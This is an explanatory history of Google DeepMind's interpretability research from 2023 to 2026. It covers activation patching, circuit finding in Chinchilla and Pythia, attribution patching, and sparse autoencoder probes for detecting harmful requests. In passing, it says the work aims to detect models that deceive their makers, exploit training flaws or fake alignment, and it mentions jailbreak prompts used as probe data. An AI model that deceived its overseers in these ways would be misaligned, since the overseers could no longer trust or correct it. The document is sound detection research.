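# How Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its view of rigor and circuits, 2023–2026

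## 2023: Can circuits explain a large language model?

Google DeepMind has a team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. In 2023 the team was testing whether researchers could reverse-engineer a large language model piece by piece. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the team was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal state into readable concepts. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to work it could check on practical tasks.

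### Transformers, circuits and patching

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to.

Most of the computation happens in two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position up to that point, attends most strongly where the query and key match, and copies a "value" from there. MLP layers work on one position at a time. They consist of thousands of neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model converts the residual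 stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

A circuit is a small set of these components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behavior. To find one, researchers mostly rely on activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

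1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, here "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose a component to test, such as one MLP layer.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the component's activations, the numbers it produces.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones.
5. See how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
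6. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the swap pushes the answer toward Paris, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Setting its activations to zero would be a less specific test, because the model might then fail for many other reasons, such as losing the information that the text is in English. Both prompts here are English sentences about a location, so patching preserves those properties and tests only what differs between the prompts. For the same reason, the result holds only for the prompts that the researchers chose. It can also depend on which of the two runs supplies the activations. The field worked through this complication over the following year.

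### The hope of 2023

Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked on transformer circuits at the AI company Anthropic, described the aim on the podcast AXRP (2023) that February, shortly before joining DeepMind. Nanda said the core of the field was understanding which algorithms a single trained model runs, even if that took a great deal of time and effort. This mattered for safety because a capable system that behaves well might have the goals its makers intended, or it might have learned to deceive them or exploit flaws in its training, and its behavior might not reveal which. Nanda thought a check for signs of misalignment would be of some use even if a team needed two years to run it on one system. A check that took a day would be better, and an automatic one that any alignment researcher could run would be better still.

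All of this depended on whether findings from small models would carry over to large ones. The main evidence that they might was the induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic had found induction heads in two-layer models, and then in every transformer they looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. But this was only one simple circuit, and Nanda told AXRP that whether findings would carry over was an empirical question on which the field did not yet have much data.

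Tom Lieberum led the team's first large test of it, which Vladimir Mikulik had proposed. Matthew Rahtz and János Kramár did much of the engineering, and Nanda, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving advised. Nanda did not yet run the team. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda had expected to work as an individual researcher but took over when the previous lead stepped down.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

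Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) published the results in July in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They saw two weaknesses in earlier circuit research. First, the models were small. One of the best-known circuits, which identifies the person who is a sentence's indirect object, came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Second, researchers had usually shown which components mattered and how information flowed between them, but had paid less attention to what the information was. The new study tried to address both weaknesses using Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads in each layer.

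The task came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions with answers labeled A to D. The model has to know the right answer and also produce its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 32% when the researchers graded it on the text of the answer and 26%, about chance, when they graded it on the letter. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% on the text and 68% on the letter. On artificial questions that required no knowledge, just picking the option that matched a given token, only the largest model beat chance. Matching answers to letters was therefore the kind of small, rule-like skill that had suited circuit analysis before, and the smaller models lacked it. The researchers studied how Chinchilla gets from the answer to the letter, not how it knows the answer.

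The search began with some arithmetic. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so the logits are, up to a scaling factor, a plain sum of contributions:

logits = W × (sum of all attention head and MLP outputs) ÷ RMS

Here W is the matrix that converts the stream into token scores, and RMS measures the stream's overall size. This let the researchers calculate how much each component directly raised the correct letter's score above the other three, without a separate run for each component. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers confirmed that these components mattered by patching. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model recovered most of the accuracy it would have had on the first question.

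The team then used attention patterns to work out what some of these heads were doing. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Other heads spread their attention evenly over the four letters, or attended to a single letter regardless of which answer was right. Earlier in the model, the team found heads that gather information from the text of the correct answer and pass it to the end of the prompt, where it helps form the correct letter heads' query.

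So researchers could use the existing tools to find a circuit in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. In an informal summary for the team, Nanda wrote that nothing had fundamentally broken at scale, although the engineering was painful and finding the circuit had taken many months of manual work.

Working out what the correct letter heads were matching proved harder. Lieberum and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts and split each into its average (q̄, k̄) and the part specific to the prompt (q′, k′). The match between a query and a key then breaks into four terms:

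q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

Only the last term carried significant information about which letter was correct. The researchers compressed those prompt-specific parts to three dimensions using singular value decomposition, a method for finding the directions along which data vary most. The three dimensions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation, and on ordinary questions the heads' attention worked as well with the compressed queries and keys as with the full ones. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed toward the matching corner.

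A natural reading is that the space encodes "Nth item in a list": the query stands for "second item", say, and matches the key at the second label. On that reading it should not matter what the labels are, so the team changed them. Altering the punctuation or dropping the introductory sentence made no significant difference. Replacing A to D with random capital letters did. The compressed queries and keys now recovered only between a third and a half of the loss, the measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer. The new queries and keys still pointed in roughly the old directions, but with less strength. Part of what the heads use is apparently a general sense of position in a list, and part of it belongs to the letters A, B, C and D. (The numbers 1 to 4 made a poor test, because Chinchilla itself did badly with them.)

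The researchers also tried to write the heads' operation as a few lines of code, and found that names such as "item number" were only approximately right. They expected the missing detail to matter for odd inputs, such as a list labeled 1, 2, C, D. The explanation weakened when the labels changed, which is a serious gap for an auditor, because anyone looking for hidden misbehavior needs to know what a model will do in cases unlike the ones already examined.

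### Looking for facts in the neurons

Nanda guessed that circuits are messy at every scale and concluded that researchers could study the mess in small models, where experiments run faster. Five months after the Chinchilla paper, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) published *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts about their attempt to do this. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model one twenty-fifth the size of Chinchilla, with the more ambitious aim of explaining a computation down to the individual neurons of the MLP layers.

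Most known circuits consisted of a few attention heads. Neurons were harder to interpret because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Facts seemed useful for studying superposition because there are always more of them to store. The team used prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football, keeping only athletes for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

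The first stage went well. In the second post, the Google DeepMind researchers broke the circuit into three steps. The first two attention layers combine the parts of the name, the next five MLP layers look up the athlete, and later attention heads read off the sport. When the researchers replaced the last step with a linear classifier built from the weights of one attention head, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. For athletes with two-token names, they could reduce the lookup to the five MLP layers alone and still get the sport right 86% of the time.

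The remaining question was how those five layers do it. They can't just add up evidence from each name separately, because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball but a Michael Duncan might not. Something in the layers must respond to the combination of names, and the third Google DeepMind post tested two ideas about what that might be.

On the simpler idea, individual neurons detect "Michael" and "Jordan" together and directly output everything the model knows about him, with many neurons sharing the work for each athlete. Three experiments told against it:

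- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, although on this idea the layers should work side by side.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- The team measured how much more a neuron responded to the full name than its responses to the separate names would predict. In the neurons that feed the sport-reading head, typically only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest came from earlier layers.

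The other idea was "hash and lookup", in which early layers scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, and later layers map the codes to sports. The early layers did break up the simple sum of the two names, as the idea predicts. But pure scrambling should hide the sport until the lookup begins, and a classifier could read the sport throughout, with steadily growing accuracy. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. The team rejected the strong version of the hypothesis. It thought a weaker version might be partly true, but found that very hard to prove or disprove. One experiment that first seemed to support the hypothesis turned out not to distinguish between the explanations.

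The team's one neat find was a neuron that fires more for baseball players. Disabling it raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also fired on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links", and it accounted for only part of the lookup. The team concluded in its post that it had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal.

Nanda and colleagues offered a possible reason for the failure. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so a model has to store the two facts separately, and nothing in training pushes it to store them in a way that people can read. Small networks that the team trained to memorize arbitrary labels were no easier to interpret. The evidence is limited, however, because 1,500 facts are not much data for working out what five layers of about 10,000 neurons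 each do. The researchers stopped after six or seven months of full-time work and said they were nowhere near ruling out an explanation. They had also deliberately chosen a task with little structure, but the account of what the components meant was also incomplete for Chinchilla's letter-matching, which had plenty of structure.

The team took the result as "meaningful evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering everything". They advised treating the early layers as a black box that turns names into representations, and studying how later circuits use those representations. The result did not make them much more pessimistic about using interpretability for safety, which they thought did not require a complete account. A commenter on the post, LawrenceC, expressed a more cautious hope that the reasoning that matters for safety might not depend much on memorization that nobody can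 interpret. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said that they, along with other evidence, had moved him away from ambitious interpretability. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile from a program in which he mentors junior researchers, dates his growing pessimism from the middle of 2024, so the posts were an early influence on him, before he changed course.

Finding the components had worked, but it left some results unexplained. In Chinchilla, a component's direct contribution to the logits only partly matched the effect of patching it. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects under patching, and on questions where B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components seemed harmful. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suspected that other parts of the model might be compensating for the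 patched components, in which case the experiment was partly measuring that compensation. They called for studies comparing patching methods so that the field could settle on a standard set of tools.

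## 2023–2024: Making patching evidence more reliable

In September 2023, two months after Lieberum and colleagues called for comparisons of patching methods, Zhang and Nanda (2023) published one in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Fred Zhang, of UC Berkeley, was an intern at Google, and Nanda signed it as an independent researcher, so it was not a team paper. They repeated several known experiments with small changes of method, and the findings often changed.

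### Same model, different findings

Each experiment patched activations from a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", into a run on a corrupted version of that prompt and measured how much this restored the right answer, "Paris".

They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the model's representations of the key words, while token replacement swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum". They also compared three metrics:

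- the probability of the right answer
- the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer
- KL divergence, which compares all the model's output probabilities with those of the clean run

The tasks ranged from completing Python documentation in a four-layer model to arithmetic in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise to argue that language models look up facts in their early-middle MLP layers. On 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda found the same peak in patching effects around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but it almost disappeared when they used token replacement. Across their factual recall settings, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as token replacement did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to four times, so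 no fixed factor can correct the older results.

Part of the peak for facts also came from restoring several neighboring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

The choice of corruption also changed which attention heads looked important. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Using logit difference, Zhang and Nanda flagged five heads as helpful when they added noise and five when they replaced tokens, but only three heads were the same.

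To see why, they looked inside the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". A few "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement changed the second "John" to "Mary", and the heads worked as before with the two names' roles switched. When noise was added instead, they split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. When the researchers restored the earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention, the logit difference recovered fully after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only to 0.49 after noise. They took this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, so the experiment partly measures a broken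 mechanism.

The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

Probability had a different weakness, because it could miss heads that lower the right answer's score, which researchers also need to find. Token replacement had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant about −0.027 or lower. One known harmful head scored −0.022, so they missed it. They found it with logit difference, because logits have no lower limit.

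Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended token replacement and logit difference. But when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, they missed at least two of the three name movers in the circuit with every combination of corruption method and metric, including the recommended one. They found all three with nearly every combination when they corrupted the other two names instead.

### What breaks a behavior and what restores it

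All of those experiments copied clean activations into a corrupted run. In April 2024, Nanda and Stefan Heimersheim, who was not on the team, published a practical guide explaining why copying corrupted activations into a clean run can give a different result. The guide is based on their experience and worked examples, and includes no new large experiment.

Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. If the behavior breaks, the component was necessary. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run. If the behavior returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. Suppose that components A and B both feed into C, and that only C affects the output. Patching one component at a time then gives these results:

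| How C works | Components that noising reveals | Components that denoising reveals |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | A, B and C | C only |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | C only | A, B and C |

Restoring A does nothing in the AND case because B is still corrupted, and breaking A does nothing in the OR case because B still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss two-thirds of the circuit.

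Denoising can also miss earlier components that helped produce a behavior. A late component's clean activation already reflects their clean outputs, so restoring that component alone can bring the behavior back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair. Denoising only the neuron restores the answer without revealing the head's role.

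The OR case occurs in real models. When researchers disable a name mover in GPT-2 small, backup heads that normally do little take over part of its work. This self-repair makes the disabled head look less important than it was. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected this kind of compensation in Chinchilla, and three members of that study co-wrote *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which the guide cites for the size of self-repair. If a component added X to a logit, the backups restored about 0.7X, so patching shows a loss of only about 0.3X. Heimersheim and Nanda thought the original component would usually remain visible, because even 0.3X is a fairly large effect. That is reasonable for a strong component, but a moderately important one could fall below the threshold.

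The guide separates exploratory patching, which looks for a circuit, from confirmatory patching, which tests one. Researchers explore by patching components one at a time, using prompts that differ in a single respect. To test a circuit, they need prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle. They then noise every component outside the circuit at once and check that the behavior persists.

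Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most for exploration. Components' effects on logits roughly add up, as in the Chinchilla study. Their effects on probabilities are less even, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference also cancels out the effects of components that raise the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally and so don't affect the choice between them.

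The difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers can still mislead. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that simply damages the model will lower that probability and improve the difference without bringing the model any closer to the right answer. The guide recommends checking the two answers separately and computing several metrics, since they take little extra compute once the model has run.

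Two further problems limit what researchers can conclude from a successful test. First, a claim about a circuit covers only the kinds of prompts they tested. If they change "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will miss the components that prepare to name a country, because both prompts call for one.

The other problem is harmful components. If a model's helpful heads add 10 to the logit difference and its harmful heads subtract 5, the total is 5. A proposed circuit with half the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones also scores 5, so it looks complete. KL divergence would penalize some of these mistakes, but it would also track changes in the output that have nothing to do with the task. Heimersheim and Nanda called this an unsolved problem.

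### Searching billions of components

Even the better experiments were slow, because activation patching needs a separate run for each component, and more to average over many prompts. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens if each neuron is counted separately at every position. In their March 2024 paper *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and two colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a shortcut.

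The shortcut is attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda had described in an earlier blog post. It predicts the result of a patch from the gradient, a measure of how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

AtP uses two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) to get the activations for the clean and corrupted prompts, and one backward pass to get the gradients. From these, it estimates the effect of patching each component on that pair of prompts. Researchers can then check the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. Overestimating a component's effect wastes one check, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never be checked, so the team concentrated on these false negatives and found two main causes.

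The first is saturated attention. A head turns its matching scores into attention weights with a function called softmax, which flattens out when one position gets nearly all the attention. Suppose a patch lowers one position's score from 7 to −7, relative to the alternatives. Its weight falls from 0.999 to 0.001. But the curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.013. The team fixed this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes.

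The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components, which can have opposite signs. In a hypothetical case, the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the true total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, making it −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

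The team's remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and then combines the absolute values of the results. Suppose the model in the example has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.0025. GradDrop adds these results and divides by 10, one less than the number of layers, for a score of about 0.10. This is twice the true effect, but high enough for the component to get a proper check. GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer.

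AtP with both fixes is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the most important components. Plain AtP needed fewer passes than all the alternatives, including patching components one by one, in fixed blocks and in random subsets. AtP\* generally found important components that AtP had missed. Both did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text snippets, which suggests that they don't depend on carefully matched prompts.

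The evidence for cancellation is weaker. GradDrop corrected severe underestimates for three neurons in Pythia 12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation cannot explain its underestimate.

AtP\* may still miss important components, so the team added a statistical check. Researchers set aside the top-ranked components and patch many random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compare the average result when it is in the subset with the average when it is left out. From these differences they calculate, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%, the largest effect any missed component is likely to have. The method assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, but self-repair can break this assumption.

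Their recommendations depend on the job:

- For a single pair of prompts, use AtP\*.
- For attention components over many prompts, use AtP with the softmax fix. GradDrop helps less here, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.
- For neurons over many prompts, use plain AtP.
- For whole layers, consider ordinary activation patching, since a large change is harder to predict from a gradient.

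All of these tests used activation patching as the ground truth. They measured whether AtP\* finds the components that activation patching would call important, and how much compute it needed. They did not test whether anyone's explanation of those components is correct, which is where the work on Chinchilla and on sports facts had difficulty. AtP\* also does not remove the faults of activation patching. If backups hide a component's importance, even a perfect estimate of the patching effect will miss it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that they had not compared their results with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand.

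### Attribution patching since 2024

The fairest comparison of the methods came from outside the team. In April 2025 Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits by how well they reproduce a model's behavior. The benchmark keeps a growing share of the model's connections, in the order that a method ranks them, and replaces the rest with activations from another prompt. A score of 0 means that the circuit matches the full model at every size. Following Zhang and Nanda, it measures behavior by logit difference. These are some of its scores on the indirect-object task:

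| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching of connections, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact activation patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values, while plain attribution patching uses a single point. Attribution patching of connections with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. Ranking whole components did poorly, partly because the benchmark treats a circuit that includes a component as including all of that component's outgoing connections, which makes such circuits large.

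The bottom row matters most for AtP\*. Attribution patching approximates exact patching, yet on Qwen the exact method produced a much worse circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of patching many at once. If the second reason is right, agreement with activation patching is an imperfect goal even for finding circuits.

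*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Berlin with Nanda as a co-author, improved the estimate further. It replaced the gradient with coefficients from an older method for tracing a network's output back through its layers, and required the same amount of computation. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the estimate's correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The low starting figure fits the AtP\* team's warning about large components. *RelP* compared its method with plain AtP, so it does not show an advantage over AtP\*.

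Self-repair also occurs within single attention heads. When one position loses attention, softmax redistributes it to the others, and if these carry similar information, the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that gradients can then vanish even for influential attention scores. Its correction, GIM, estimates the effect of changing several scores together and achieved the best results at the time on the benchmark's circuit-finding track.

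The most detailed measurements of the error are from June 2026. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects in each task and expressed it as a share of the full range of effects. For plain attribution patching, the error ranged from 7% to 69% across models of up to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was 20% on the indirect-object task and 53% on factual recall.

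They traced most of this error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and argued that fixes at the patched component, such as the softmax correction in AtP\*, are therefore incomplete. They left AtP\* out of their experiments because it works at a different level of detail, so this remains an argument without a direct comparison. Their own method adds a term for how the gradient itself changes:

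estimated effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation, g is the gradient, and H describes the curvature of the output. Applying the correction in five small steps cut Llama's error on the indirect-object task from 20% to 4%, but on factual recall it cut the error only from 53% to 49%.

Plain attribution patching ranked attention heads more reliably than it estimated the size of their effects. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its top 20 heads included 19 of the 20 most important ones. The missing head ranked seventh by true effect and 27th by estimate. This supports using the method as Kramár and colleagues proposed, to choose which components to check, but not treating its estimates as measurements.

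Researchers still use attribution patching that way. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to components and connections to find which ones pull a model's answers toward a number it has already seen. In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang reported in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a few components account for most of the method's error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. They therefore patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

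## 2024–March 2025: Why the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders

Patching can show which components matter for a behavior, but researchers still have to work out what those components represent. Nanda and colleagues had mostly failed to work this out for the neurons that look up sports facts. In 2024 the team put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it hoped would produce units that were easier to interpret than neurons.

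### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate neural network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues write the two steps as:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

x is the activation, a list of n numbers. The first step turns it into f, a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry is the strength of one latent, and each latent has its own direction, a list of n numbers stored in W_dec. The second step multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation. The b terms are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets weak latents to zero.

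Training minimizes this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer latents, but usually makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from only a few latents is for each latent to represent one of the concepts that the model itself uses, even though the training doesn't specify those concepts. One latent might then respond to mentions of living rooms, and another to ungrammatical sentences.

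Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were attractive because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A dictionary with many more entries than the model has neurons could give each concept its own entry. Google DeepMind later wrote that the team had seen SAEs as a possible way to make any activation readable, which would have made much other interpretability work easier.

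An SAE describes what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how the model produced that representation or how it uses it later. Researchers can build circuits out of latents instead of neurons, but they still have to trace the connections. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates a step of the computation.

### Better scores, unclear progress

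Team members introduced two SAE designs in 2024, Gated SAEs in May and JumpReLU SAEs in July. Early SAEs penalized the total strength of the latents, which also weakened the latents that belonged in the reconstruction. Both new designs determine whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets any value below it to zero and leaves higher values unchanged.

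In August, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B version. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped other researchers would use them to tackle hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

Researchers compared SAE designs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. This showed which design had the lower error, but not how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Researchers also saw that a latent's weak activations often made no sense, and that larger SAEs found concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error.

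Readability scores for latents could also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents each detect one pair of words, while a few unreadable latents do nearly all the reconstruction. The average score would still be excellent. They recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

### Detecting harmful intent

The team decided to test SAEs on a task that someone with no interest in interpretability might care about. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible.

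The team chose to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a score. Because it uses all the numbers, it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE latents would do better on prompts unlike the training data. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have latents for them.

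The researchers trained probes on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. A prompt kept its "harmful" label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

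The researchers used 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless rewordings. The researchers put the weaker jailbreaks in the training set where they could, to make the final test harder.

The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 in both training and validation, and 0.999 out of distribution.

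SAE probes did worse. A probe using a single latent could not even fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution, where the team had expected SAE probes to have an advantage.

The team checked whether the problem lay in its SAEs. It had trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the models' own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data brought no clear further gain.

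In another test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The probe's score fell by only 0.0018 on validation-style data, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

### How much the result proved

Smith and colleagues had several doubts about their test. SAEs might have failed because this one task suited them badly. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not make it easy to detect. Or the concepts might be simple but missing from this SAE's dictionary. The SAE might also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal, so training a small probe would not favor the signal. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should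 beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data.

SAEs had also helped the linear probe. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to detect question marks. The team then noticed that the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. It removed such formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on new data.

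A commenter on the post also objected that the labels expressed a human idea of harmful intent, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concept, which might be slightly different. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse. This is a good argument for using SAEs to study models, but it doesn't help someone who needs to detect harm as people define it.

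### The same question on 113 datasets

The team also relied on a much broader comparison, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in February 2025. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and did the work in Nanda's mentoring program, with Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team as co-authors, so the study was separate from the team's own work but not fully independent of it.

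They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and applied Gemma Scope SAEs to Gemma 2 9B. They expected ordinary probes to win when there was plenty of clean data, so they also tested four harder conditions:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- one class much rarer than the other
- wrong labels on up to half the training examples
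- test data of a different kind from the training data (eight datasets)

To avoid choosing winners after seeing the test results, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test score rose. With ample data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In the other two conditions, validation data would be a poor guide, so the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probes again did worse on average.

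One possible explanation is that a latent can look like a concept from its description but work more like a detector for particular English words. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Weak baselines could also make SAEs look better than they were. When every probe used only the last token of a prompt, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The researchers then let the SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but kept the ordinary probes limited to the last token. On a sample of 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt.

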